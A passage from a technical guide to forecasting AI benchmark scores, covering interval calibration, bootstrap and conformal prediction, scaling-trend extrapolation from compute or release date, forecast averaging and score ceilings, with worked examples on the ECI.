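The organisers of the M4 competition asked for 95% intervals. According to their page, MOFC's *M4 competition*, they ranked the intervals by a score that combines width with a penalty for outcomes that fall outside, and also published how far each method's coverage was from 95%. *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019) reports that the organisers' own exponential smoothing models, with normally distributed errors, had the fourth-best intervals. That is a good result for a simple method, but the rank doesn't show how often the intervals contained the outcome.

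For the M3 series, Smyl and colleagues counted how often outcomes fell below various points of the forecast distribution. Subtracting these shares gives the coverage of automatically chosen exponential smoothing models, averaged over all horizons:

| M3 series | Horizons | Coverage of 90% intervals | Outcomes above | Outcomes below | Coverage of 98% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 to 6 | 79.2% | 13.6% | 7.3% | 87.9% |
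| Quarterly | 1 to 8 | 81.5% | 10.0% | 8.5% | 91.8% |
| Monthly | 1 to 18 | 87.1% | 8.6% | 4.3% | 95.4% |
| Other | 1 to 8 | 88.4% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 96.0% |
| All | | 85.4% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 94.1% |

A calibrated 90% interval should have 5% of outcomes above it and 5% below. The yearly series are the most similar to a benchmark record because they are short and have no seasonal pattern. Their outcomes fell outside the 90% intervals twice as often as they should have, and nearly two thirds of these misses were above the interval, as in the ECI example. The 98% intervals were worse, missing 12% of yearly outcomes instead of 2%, so intervals from exponential smoothing are least reliable for rare events.

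The shortest yearly series in M3 had 14 values before the forecasts began, twice as many as the ECI had in September 2025. *Foundation or Formula?* found a similar effect of series length. On average over its nine types of artificial series, the 80% intervals of classical methods contained less than 80% of the actual values when the series had 24 observations, and at least 80% when it had 96 or more.

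Such averages can hide large errors in both directions. In the same simulations, automatic exponential smoothing missed 80% coverage by 10 percentage points in a typical scenario, sometimes above and sometimes below. TimesFM-3, a large forecasting model from Google, missed by 4.7 points on average, but its coverage still ranged from 58% to 92%.

Better assumptions about the errors can improve coverage. Long, Bergmeir and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Gibbs sampling for the local and global trend Bayesian exponential smoothing*, tested a model that makes large errors more likely than a normal distribution does and averages over plausible parameter values. On the yearly M3 series, its 90% intervals covered 83.0% of outcomes with a constant error size and 89.2% when the error size could grow with the level of the series. On the quarterly series, the better version covered only 84.4%. The model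 also allows other shapes of trend, so its advantage over standard smoothing does not come only from its treatment of errors. None of these tests used AI benchmark scores.

### Testing calibration

The forecaster should count coverage separately for each horizon, because intervals can be too wide one step ahead and too narrow four steps ahead. The forecaster should also count misses above the intervals separately from misses below them. If 10 of 100 outcomes fall above their 90% intervals and none fall below, total coverage is exactly 90%, but the forecasts are too low.

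The rolling-origin backtest of the ECI provides 18 forecasts for such a count. In the next table, the σ for each origin comes from the one-step errors known at that time, again excluding the first.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Inside the 80% interval | Above | Below | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 2 quarters | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10.2 |
| 3 quarters | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 13.9 |
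| 4 quarters | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 18.3 |

The intervals contained 17 of the 18 outcomes, or 94%, so they seem too wide. At the earliest origin, the forecaster could estimate σ only from the two large errors of late 2024, which gave 3.6 points. However, the 18 forecasts cover only six quarter-ends, and their errors overlap heavily. The count is therefore weak evidence that the intervals are too wide, just as the two misses from September 2025 are weak evidence that they are too narrow.

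Even 20 independent forecasts give only a rough estimate of coverage. If the true coverage is 80%, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or 8.9 percentage points. Observed coverage between about 62 and 98%, which means 13 to 19 hits out of 20, is therefore compatible with calibrated intervals. Intervals that covered only 60% of outcomes would still have a 42% chance of falling in that range. Measuring coverage to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 250 independent forecasts.

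The interval score combines misses and width in one number. For an interval from A to B that should miss with probability m, it is

score = (B − A) + (2/m) × distance from the outcome to the nearest bound, if the outcome is outside

A lower score is better. For an 80% interval, m is 0.2, so each point by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 10 to the score. The ECI interval for June 2026 was 11.3 points wide and missed by 0.3, for a score of 14.2. The interval from the best-fitting parameters was only 2.4 points wide but missed by 5.2, for a score of 54.

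The penalty gives forecasters a reason to report the bounds they believe. Raising the upper bound by one point adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty by 10 if the outcome is still above the new bound. This improves the score on average only if the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%, so the best upper bound has exactly a 10% chance of an outcome above it. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound.

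To average over series with different units, the M4 organisers scaled the score as in the MASE, using seasonal persistence for seasonal series. On the yearly M3 series, the scaled score for 90% intervals was 21.8 for standard exponential smoothing and 16.5 for the better model of Long and colleagues, so the latter's higher coverage did not come from excessively wide intervals.

### Bootstrap intervals and past forecast errors

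A bootstrap interval uses the actual past errors instead of a normal distribution. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the one-step errors from the history.
2. Draw one of them at random, add it to the next one-step forecast, and treat the result as the next observation. Update the level and trend with it.
3. Repeat the second step until the path reaches the longest horizon, leaving every error available for each draw.
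4. Simulate many such paths, for example 5,000, and take the 10th and 90th percentiles at each horizon as the 80% interval.

Simulation makes it easy to add features that the formula leaves out. For a frontier series, the forecaster can replace any simulated value below the record so far with that record, so no path falls. Each path can also have its own parameters. In the ECI example, drawing φ at random from 0.8, 0.9 and 0.98 for each path would include some of the uncertainty about damping.

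The method cannot simulate an error larger than those in the history. With five ECI errors, a simulated value one quarter ahead can take only five values, the highest 3.8 points above the forecast. Smyl and colleagues found that simulated intervals for standard exponential smoothing were even narrower than those from the formula. *Joint Prediction Regions for time-series models* (2024) tested bootstrap regions meant to contain a whole future path. For ARIMA models, the regions' coverage also fell further below the intended level as the horizon grew. The test used only 100 simulated paths for each region, which may explain part of the shortfall.

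A forecaster can also build intervals from backtest errors. For a forecast four quarters ahead, the forecaster collects earlier four-quarter errors, finds their 10th and 90th percentiles and adds these to the new forecast. These errors include the effects of a wrong model and badly estimated parameters, but they accumulate slowly. In September 2025, the backtest that began in December 2024 had not yet produced any four-quarter errors.

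One way round this is to take the shape of the distribution from one-step errors and the increase in width from the formula. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14,407 monthly series from M4, one to 12 months ahead. It scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. For exponential smoothing, replacing the normal distribution with the distribution of past errors improved the score by 3.3% when the errors came from the fit and by 1.8% when they came from a backtest.

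Errors from the fit surprisingly did better than errors from the backtest, even though fitting can shrink errors a lot. Each series had 27 years of data, so a handful of parameters could shrink the errors only slightly, and the researchers also rescaled them to match the model's estimate of future uncertainty. The backtest also had 72 fewer errors. Shrinkage is far more serious with seven observations and five fitted parameters. The researchers expect smaller benefits on quarterly and yearly data, where there are fewer errors to learn from.

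### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also builds intervals from past errors, but it chooses the cut-off in a way that guarantees coverage under one condition. The split version works as follows:

1. Divide the history into an earlier and a later part, and fit the forecasting method on the earlier part only.
2. Forecast the n observations in the later part and write down the absolute errors.
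3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a coverage of 80%, calculate 0.8 × (n + 1), round it up to a whole number k, and take the k-th smallest error.
5. Add this error to the new forecast and subtract it to get the two bounds.

The condition is exchangeability, meaning the n past errors and the new one would be equally likely in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. Its chance of being no larger than the k-th smallest past error is at least k/(n + 1), and the rounding ensures that this is at least 80%. The errors don't have to be normally distributed, and the forecasting model doesn't have to be correct, although a bad model produces wide intervals.

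If k is larger than n, the number of past errors, there is no k-th error and the interval has to be infinite. An 80% interval therefore needs at least four past errors, since 0.8 × 5 = 4. With three, k would be 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, rounded up to 4. A 95% interval needs at least 19, since 0.95 × 20 = 19. Collecting 19 errors from one-quarter forecasts takes almost five years.

The parameters in the ECI example were set by hand, not fitted, so all five remaining errors can serve as past errors. Their absolute values are 0.36, 0.54, 1.18, 3.36 and 3.81. Since 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which rounds up to 5, k is 5 and the interval for December 2025 is 152.5 ± 3.8, or 148.7 to 156.3. Both this interval and the normal interval, 152.5 ± 3.0, contained the outcome of 155.1.

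These intervals are symmetric, so the misses could all be on one side. Setting each bound separately from signed errors, with a 10% chance of a miss on each side, requires at least nine past errors.

If a forecasting method follows the trend well, its errors can be exchangeable even though the scores keep rising and so are not stationary. But the typical size and direction of the errors must stay the same over time. The ECI errors give some reason to doubt this, because two large positive errors are followed by three small negative ones. A later change in how fast scores rise would break the condition. Errors from forecasts several steps ahead are also correlated when the forecast periods overlap, so they are not exchangeable in general.

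### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference gives up the assumption of exchangeability and adjusts the intervals after each outcome. It replaces the fixed miss rate of 20% with a working rate m(t):

1. Start with m(1) = 0.2 and choose a step size g, for example 0.05.
2. Build the next conformal interval for a coverage of 1 − m(t).
3. After a hit, raise the working rate by 0.2 × g, which makes the next interval narrower or leaves it unchanged if the past errors stay the same.
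4. After a miss, lower the working rate by 0.8 × g, which has the opposite effect.
5. Add the new error to the list of past errors and repeat.

With g at 0.05, a hit raises the working rate by 0.01 and a miss lowers it by 0.04, so four hits cancel one miss. If the working rate falls to zero or below, the interval becomes infinite, so the next outcome must be a hit.

For one-quarter ECI forecasts from September 2025, the first interval is again ± 3.8 points. The next three errors are 2.6, 1.3 and 1.5 points. All three fall inside their intervals, and these hits raise the working rate to 0.23. With eight past errors, 0.77 × 9 = 6.9, so the method takes the seventh smallest error and the interval narrows to ± 3.4. If the first two forecasts had missed instead, the working rate would have fallen to 0.12 with seven past errors. Because 0.88 × 8 is more than 7, the third interval would have been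 infinite.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments. The working rate starts at 0.2 and can never fall below −0.04, because no miss can occur once it is at or below zero. After T forecasts, the number of misses can therefore exceed 0.2 × T by at most

(0.2 + 0.04)/0.05 = 4.8

This holds for any series, including one with trends and structural breaks. The split conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability, and the normal and bootstrap intervals have no comparable guarantee even when the data are exchangeable.

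The adaptive guarantee is weak for quarterly AI data. It allows eight misses in 20 forecasts, or 60% coverage, and 20 quarterly forecasts take five years. Guaranteeing at least 75% coverage takes 96 forecasts, or 24 years. A larger step size g tightens the limit but makes the intervals change width more abruptly. With g at 0.5, a single miss would lower the working rate from 0.2 to −0.2 and make the next interval infinite. For forecasts a year ahead, the method also can't adjust to a miss until a year after the forecast is made.

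Prediction intervals can have 80% coverage in the long run even if the next one does not have an 80% chance of containing the outcome. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI could get exactly 80% coverage by giving an infinite interval four times out of five and an impossible one the fifth time. A less extreme version can easily happen with real records. If quarterly intervals contain 16 outcomes in a row while progress is steady, then miss all four after it speeds up, coverage is again 80%.

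## Extrapolating from compute, release date and general capability

Smoothing and drift extend a series using only its own past values. Scaling-trend extrapolation starts from another quantity that has grown steadily, such as the compute used to train the leading models. The forecaster fits a curve relating this quantity to the score, estimates its value at the future date, and reads the predicted score off the curve.

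### From compute or date to a score

The simplest version has one step:

score = σ(a × x + b)

Here x is either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), and σ is the same S-shaped function, or sigmoid, as in the ECI equation. The forecaster fits a and b to past scores.

When it uses release dates, this method is closely related to drift on the logit scale, where a sigmoid becomes a straight line. Five models set records on the invented benchmark that reached 60% in June 2026. A line fitted to the logits of those five scores gives 79% for June 2027, and drift on the same scale gives 80%.

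Forecasting from compute has been studied for longer. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to training compute. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Owen could predict the average score over many tasks but not the scores on individual ones.

Raw compute can mislead because developers often train a small model on more data than would be efficient, so that it is cheap to run afterwards. Owen therefore used scaled compute. The first step is to estimate the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors on text, from its number of parameters N and the number of word pieces D in its training data:

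loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, A, B, α and β are constants from earlier experiments. The second step is to find the N and D that reach the same loss with the least computation. Scaled compute is 6 × N × D for those values. This measure leaves out later training stages and any computation the model uses while answering, which became important when developers began to release reasoning models in late 2024.

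### Two steps through general capability

A two-step method first forecasts a general measure of capability, z, and then converts it to a score on the benchmark of interest:

- Step 1: z = c × x + d
- Step 2: score = σ(e × z + f)

This approach builds on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which applied principal component analysis to a table of models and benchmark scores. The first principal component, PC-1, is the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It explained about 80% of that variation.

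The ECI can play the same role. Suppose the frontier stands at 150 and gains 14 points a year, so the forecast for next year is 164. With the slopes and difficulties given earlier, the second step predicts a rise from 72% to 98% on ARC-AGI and from 59% to 82% on WeirdML. If the ECI reached only 159, the predictions would be 95% on ARC-AGI and 75% on WeirdML. The same error in the ECI forecast therefore matters less on ARC-AGI, where the curve is already flat.

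Putting the first equation into the second gives

score = σ(ec × x + ed + f)

which has the same form as the one-step method. A two-step forecast can be more accurate only because the forecaster estimates the curve from more data. The first step can include models that nobody tested on the benchmark, and the second can include models that never set a record. A new benchmark may have only three or four records, but dozens of weaker models may have taken it.

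The second step is unreliable when every model still scores close to zero, because the data cover only the flat lower end of the curve. Ho and colleagues suspect that this makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If so, its predicted scores on those benchmarks will be too low.

### A backtest of six methods

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard of open models. Each method used either release date or compute to predict the benchmark score, either directly or by first predicting PC-1 or Elo. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The six target benchmarks covered instruction following, mathematics, science questions and several kinds of reasoning.

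The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They fitted each method on the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it on the first two and tested it on the third, and finally fitted it on the first three and tested it on the fourth. PC-1 used only data from before each test period and left out the benchmark being predicted. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points, counting only models on the frontier:

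| Route to the score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Release date predicted scores better than compute in both two-step methods, although it contains no information about how a developer trained the model. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date captures both growth in compute and improvements in training methods. The extra step reduced the error in three of the four cases, but predicting from compute through Elo gave the largest error of all six methods.

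These differences are uncertain because each test group had only nine or ten models, few of them on the frontier. Some test periods were as short as two months, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

The comparison also did not include persistence, drift or smoothing forecasts. If a record rises by 6 points a quarter, a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, will be about 4 points too low after two months, so an RMSE of 8.2 points may be no better than persistence. The figures cannot be compared with those of Thomas and colleagues, who reported the MAE for unchanged models.

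A separate test measured only the second step, using all models, not just frontier models. Scores predicted from a new model's actual PC-1 had an RMSE of 6.8 points, compared with 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for date. PC-1 and Elo have an advantage here because they are known only after someone has tested or rated the model. The result is useful for estimating a missing score for an existing model, but a forecaster looking a year ahead has to predict PC-1 or Elo first.

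### Forecasts with two levels of effort

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs, Cybench of cybersecurity exercises, and RE-Bench of machine learning research tasks. They used the method that predicts Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo. It had come second in the backtest, but Elo ratings were available for almost every leading model.

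An agent's score depends heavily on the software around the model and the effort spent on tuning it, which the researchers call elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their own simple setup, while the best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. They therefore made a low-elicitation forecast, fitted only to 17 models in the simple setup, and a high-elicitation forecast that also used the best public results.

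| Benchmark | January 2026, low | January 2026, high | High forecast reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

On RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of a human expert, the forecast for January 2026 was 0.73. The forecast reached 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

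The two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified differ by 33 points only because they assume different elicitation. The 87% forecast refers to the best public score from January 2026, while the 54% forecast refers to an agent limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. A leaderboard score of 75% would fall below the first forecast and above the second, so quoting only one of them afterwards could make the method look biased in either direction.

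The researchers calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, refitting the curves on 10,000 random resamples of the data. Resampling measures how much a fitted curve depends on which models are in the data. It does not account for a future record that lies far from the curve, or for a new way of training models. The researchers say their forecasts could be too low because they did not account for models using more computation while answering.

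### Extrapolating general capability itself

A forecaster interested in overall progress can stop after the first step. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the record scores on their capability scale, the forerunner of the ECI. The frontier gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5, which scored 2.09, and GPT-5, which scored 2.65. Extending the line from October 2025 put the frontier at about 4.4 units by October 2028.

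Part of this forecast can already be checked by converting it to the ECI scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on the old scale and 130 on the ECI, while GPT-5 scored 2.65 and 150. The gap of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 ECI points, so the trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year. Extending that trend from GPT-5's release in August 2025 gives an ECI record of about 162 at the end of June 2026. The actual record was 162.5.

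That is a very good forecast, but drift from the September 2025 origin did equally well, with 161.7. Both methods extend past progress in a straight line, and progress happened to continue at nearly the same average rate. The conversion between the scales is accurate only to about a point, because later editions of the index changed some of the scores.

Ho and colleagues also backtested the trend from a single origin, the start of September 2024. The fitted line slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose this date as an especially hard test because OpenAI released its first reasoning models just afterwards. Every model that later raised the frontier was a reasoning model.

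A line with one bend, fitted to the history, has a slope of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after, so the forecaster has to decide whether to extend the average slope of 0.55 or the recent 0.69. For June 2026, the average slope gives an ECI of 162 and the recent slope gives about 165, while the actual value was 162.5. For the end of September, the average slope gives 165 and the recent slope gives 169, while the record was at least 167. A year of outcomes is not enough to choose between them. The bend itself is also uncertain, because the researchers' test for a speed-up found one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

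Training compute accounts for only part of the trend. Ho and colleagues describe capability as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b rises as training methods improve. From three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, they estimated k at 0.168. At that value, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points. Better methods added about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, more than half of the total trend. This split is very rough, because k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families.

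A curve fitted to compute across many years of models includes the effects of both compute and training methods, because compute grew as methods improved. This works as long as the two keep advancing together. If compute stopped growing but methods kept improving, the compute curve would predict no progress. A curve fitted to release date would predict too much, because it would keep rising at the old rate even though compute had stopped growing.

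### Trends in the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures general capability by the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Its forecasts assume exponential growth, so the logarithm of the time horizon H follows a straight line in the release date t:

ln(H) = a + b × t

The doubling time is ln(2)/b. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the data, the doubling time was about seven months for models from 2019 to 2025 but 89 days for models since 2024.

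A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. A horizon of four hours would therefore grow to 13 hours after a year on the first trend and 69 hours on the second. Both trends come from fitting the same equation to the same data, but over different periods. The longer period includes more models and a much wider range of ability, but it gives a poor estimate of the current pace if progress has sped up. The shorter period follows the recent pace more closely, but it has fewer models, so one or two unusually strong releases near the end can greatly shorten the estimated doubling time. Researchers also disagree about whether an exponential is the right curve to fit.

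The capability scale of Ho and colleagues provides a second route to the time horizon. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models for which both measures existed and tested it on the rest:

H in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with C at 2.65, this gives a time horizon of about three hours. The R² (the share of variation explained) was high, at 0.85. Individual benchmarks usually predicted the time horizon less well, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified did worse than predicting the average time horizon.

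Because the horizon depends exponentially on C, an error of 0.1 in the forecast of C puts the forecast horizon off by a factor of about 1.45. For October 2028, Ho and colleagues estimate a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be 168-hour weeks, so the same horizon would be about four times as many 40-hour working weeks.

### Do the intervals hold for later models?

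Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested a compute curve on later models. Instead of an average score, they estimated a boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of training compute should not exceed:

boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀(compute))

Here y₀ is the lowest value of the boundary and y₀ + L is its ceiling, which is estimated from the data and can be below 100%. The fit penalizes each point a model scores above the boundary 49 times as heavily as each point a model scores below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models.

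The data covered thousands of open-weight models on the same six benchmarks that Pimpale and colleagues used. The researchers divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the other three each lasting a quarter. They fitted the boundary on one period and counted how many models in the next period stayed below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest mathematics problems, and to a lesser extent on instruction following, too many models from the second period exceeded the boundary fitted on the first.

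This tests predictions on future dates, but only one quarter ahead and within the range of compute already seen. It excludes models trained with more compute than any before them, which are often the ones that set records. If coverage is 96% instead of 98%, an error of only 2 points, twice as many models as intended exceed the boundary.

The study included a simple baseline, a constant boundary that ignores compute. The baseline's average coverage error on the later models was 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. Using compute improved the forecast, but much of the accuracy came from the best scores changing little from one quarter to the next.

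The boundary cannot replace a prediction interval for the record. If 100 independent models each have a 2% chance of exceeding the boundary, the chance that at least one does is 87%. So the record will usually exceed the boundary, even if the boundary is perfectly calibrated for individual models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 models that were missing from the leaderboard, some released up to a year after the last period. The old boundaries still held for the best of these models on most benchmarks, with mathematics again the main exception. In a related analysis by model size, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the earliest date to 94% at the latest on the hard mathematics problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. A forecaster who relied on model size alone would have missed nearly all of the progress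 in mathematics.

Two-sided intervals are the aim of Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. Their method gives every model four skills: mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. For each skill,

skill = family effect + β₁ ln(size) + β₂ ln(data) + β₃ ln(size) × ln(data)

A family is a group of models that share a design and training recipe but differ in size, and the family effect measures how efficiently that recipe turns size and data into skill. A sigmoid with a floor for guessing then converts a weighted sum of the four skills into a predicted score. To build an interval, the researchers repeatedly draw plausible values for the parameters and the family effect, simulate a score from each draw, and take the middle 95% of the results. The intervals therefore include uncertainty about the fitted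 parameters, which the standard formula for exponential smoothing leaves out.

Nearly all of the 95% intervals contained the actual scores of the held-out models. However, the researchers chose these models by size, not by date. To predict the scores of the largest Llama 3 model, for example, the method could use the smaller Llama 3 model from the same release, as well as models released later. The result shows that the intervals work for filling in missing members of a known family, but not how they would perform on next year's models.

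In another test in the same study, a curve based on compute alone had an average MAE of 14.2 percentage points over 12 benchmarks. Adding a separate starting level for each family reduced it to 4.8. The two-skill version of the four-skill method had an MAE of 7.9, so it was less accurate than the compute curve with family starting levels, despite being more elaborate. A forecaster in 2026 cannot know the family effect of a model that a company will design in 2027, so the compute-only error may be a better guide to accuracy a year ahead.

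### Comparison with methods that use only past scores

| Method | Data needed | Tests on later AI scores | Upper limit | After a change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped trend | Past records | One step ahead, for unchanged models | Needs the logit scale | Adjusts over a few quarters |
| Date to score | Past records and release dates | Some only two months long | Part of the curve, usually at 100% | Adjusts slowly |
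| Compute to score | Compute of past and future models | One quarter ahead, within the known range | Part of the curve | Misses gains from better methods |
| Date to capability to score | Capability estimates for many models, scores for some | Some only two months long | Part of the second step | First step adjusts slowly |
| Trend in a capability index | Many benchmarks that share models | About a year, from very few origins | None | Adjusts slowly |

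The last column follows from how each method weights the data. Suppose a record gains 2 points a quarter for eight quarters and then 6 points a quarter for two, ending 28 points above its starting value. A straight line fitted to all 11 values has a slope of 2.5 points a quarter. Holt's method, with the same parameters as in the ECI example, has raised its trend to 3.9. If the new pace continues, the next value will be 34. Holt's method forecasts 31.1, and the fitted line gives 26.1, which is below the existing record of 28.

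A fitted line does not have to pass through the latest value, so this can happen whenever progress speeds up. The forecaster can fix it by starting from the current record and using only the line's slope, which raises the forecast to 30.5. A sigmoid can be adjusted in the same way on the logit scale. If the pace of progress has not changed and the latest record is a lucky result, the adjustment makes the forecast worse because it starts from a value that is too high.

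A fitted line's slow response to new data can also be an advantage. In September 2025, three slow quarters lowered the damped-trend forecast for the ECI, but they would have had little effect on a long-run line.

For a benchmark with only two or three records, a two-step method may be the only reasonable choice, because there is almost no series to smooth. As records accumulate, the benchmark's own history becomes more informative than a general relationship that may not suit it. Ho and colleagues make a similar point about their index, suggesting that forecasters extrapolate a benchmark's own data when its scores depend on a skill that a single capability number does not capture well.

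### What a fair comparison requires

The rolling-origin backtest described earlier can include all of these methods, but scaling methods need some further rules:

- Future inputs must be forecasts. The target date is known in advance, but the compute of next year's models is not.
- Elo ratings, like ECI scores, must date from the origin, because they depend on which other models are in the pool.
- The outcome must use the same level of elicitation as the data behind the forecast.
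- The researcher must fix the fitting window in advance, along with the other settings.
- If a backtest selects the best of six methods, the winner needs a new test on later data, because the lowest of six noisy errors tends to be too optimistic.

The first rule can make a noticeable difference. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. If it actually doubled every six months, it would grow fourfold a year. With k at 0.168, a forecast based on the nine-month estimate would then put capability 0.08 units too low after one year, or nearly 2 ECI points. A backtest that used the actual compute of later models would hide this error.

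Human forecasts can go into the same test if the forecasters recorded them at the forecast origin. The test then shows whether people improve on the trend when they depart from it. Suppose the trend gives 70%, the median forecaster predicts 80%, and the score turns out to be 74%. The forecaster was right to go higher, but should have gone only 40% as far above the trend. Over many questions, the researcher can estimate this share by regressing (outcome − trend) on (human forecast − trend). A share near zero would mean that people should have followed the trend, and a share near one would mean that they were right to depart from it by as much as they did. A single year's survey gives weak evidence, because one surprising model release can affect most of its questions.

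### Averaging the forecasts

If no method is clearly best, the forecaster can average the forecasts from several. The error of the average is the average of the errors, so it is never larger than the typical error of the separate forecasts. It is smaller when some forecasts are too high and others too low.

In the ECI backtest, for example, drift had an MAE of 5.1 points over the three forecasts made four quarters ahead, and the damped trend had an MAE of 2.7. Drift was too high each time, while the damped trend was too low twice and almost exact once. Their equally weighted average had an MAE of 2.4, lower than either. Averaging helped less for the June 2026 forecast made from the September 2025 origin. The damped trend gave 156.6 and the trend of Ho and colleagues about 162, for an average of 159.3. Both forecasts were too low, so the average was more accurate than the damped trend but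 less accurate than the trend of Ho and colleagues.

The benefit depends on how closely the errors are related. If two unbiased forecasts have errors with the same standard deviation s and a correlation r, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

s × √((1 + r)/2)

If two forecasts each have an error standard deviation of 4 points, averaging them lowers it to 2.8 points when their errors are unrelated, but only to 3.8 when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Drift, Holt's method and a line fitted to release dates all extend the same past growth, so averaging the three reduces the error little. A damped trend and a two-step forecast are a better pair because the information they use overlaps less.

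Equal weights are the sensible default here. Estimating better weights requires many past outcomes, and most benchmarks have too few even to rank the methods. The M3 results also support simple averaging, though on other kinds of series.

The forecaster also has to choose the scale on which to average. Forecasts of 60% and 90% average to 75% on the raw scale and 79% on the logit scale. Dates are harder to average, because a damped trend may never reach a threshold that a fitted line crosses next year. A better approach is to average each method's probability that the score will reach the threshold by a fixed date. If one method gives 20% and another 60%, the combined probability is 40%.

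## Score ceilings, sudden jumps and changes of pace

### Near the ceiling

Extending a straight line through raw scores means predicting that they will keep rising at the same pace. Near the top of a percentage scale they can't, because too few wrong answers are left to correct. On ARC-AGI-2, the second in the ARC Prize Foundation's series of puzzle benchmarks, the record rose from 84.6% on 12 February 2026 to 92.5% on 9 July, a gain of 7.9 points in 147 days. Another 147 days at that pace would put it at 100.4% on 3 December. A straight line in logits gives 96.5% for the same date.

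Damping the raw-score line only delays when the forecast passes 100%. With a damping factor of φ = 0.9 per 147-day step, the forecast is 99.6% for December and 106% for the end of April 2027.

The signed errors show the problem before a forecast passes 100%. Suppose a record rises by exactly 0.8 logits a quarter, starting at 16.8% and then 31.0%, and the forecaster always adds the latest change in the raw score to the latest record:

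| Actual record | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 45.2% | +4.8 |
| 69.0% | 69.0% | 0.0 |
| 83.2% | 88.0% | −4.8 |
| 91.7% | 97.4% | −5.7 |
| 96.1% | 100.2% | −4.1 |

The errors change sign around the middle of the scale. If they turn negative as the record score rises, the forecaster should switch to logits.

The logit line assumes a ceiling of 100%. If faulty questions kept the true ceiling of ARC-AGI-2 at 95%, the same two records would give a December forecast of 94.4%. The shape of the curve matters less here. A Gompertz curve, an S-curve that rises fastest at 37% of its ceiling instead of halfway up, gives 96.4% with a ceiling of 100%, almost the same as the logit line.

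Forecasters can try to estimate the ceiling from the scores themselves. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the running maximum on five benchmarks, with data up to December 2025. He chose between them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is the AICc without its correction for short series. Lower values are better.

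| Benchmark | Points | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line | Ceiling of the best curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

The estimated ceiling for HumanEval is impossible, and most of the differences in AIC are small. The AIC also penalizes extra parameters too little when there are so few points. Both S-curves have four parameters and the line has two. If we used the AICc, which corrects for small samples, and counted the error variance as a parameter, the straight line would rank first on all five benchmarks. For MMLU, the correction adds 60 to the logistic curve's AIC and 8 to the line's. Scores can't follow a straight line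 past 100%, so this result only means that seven to ten points are too few to locate a ceiling. Checking a sample of the questions for errors is a better way to estimate the ceiling.

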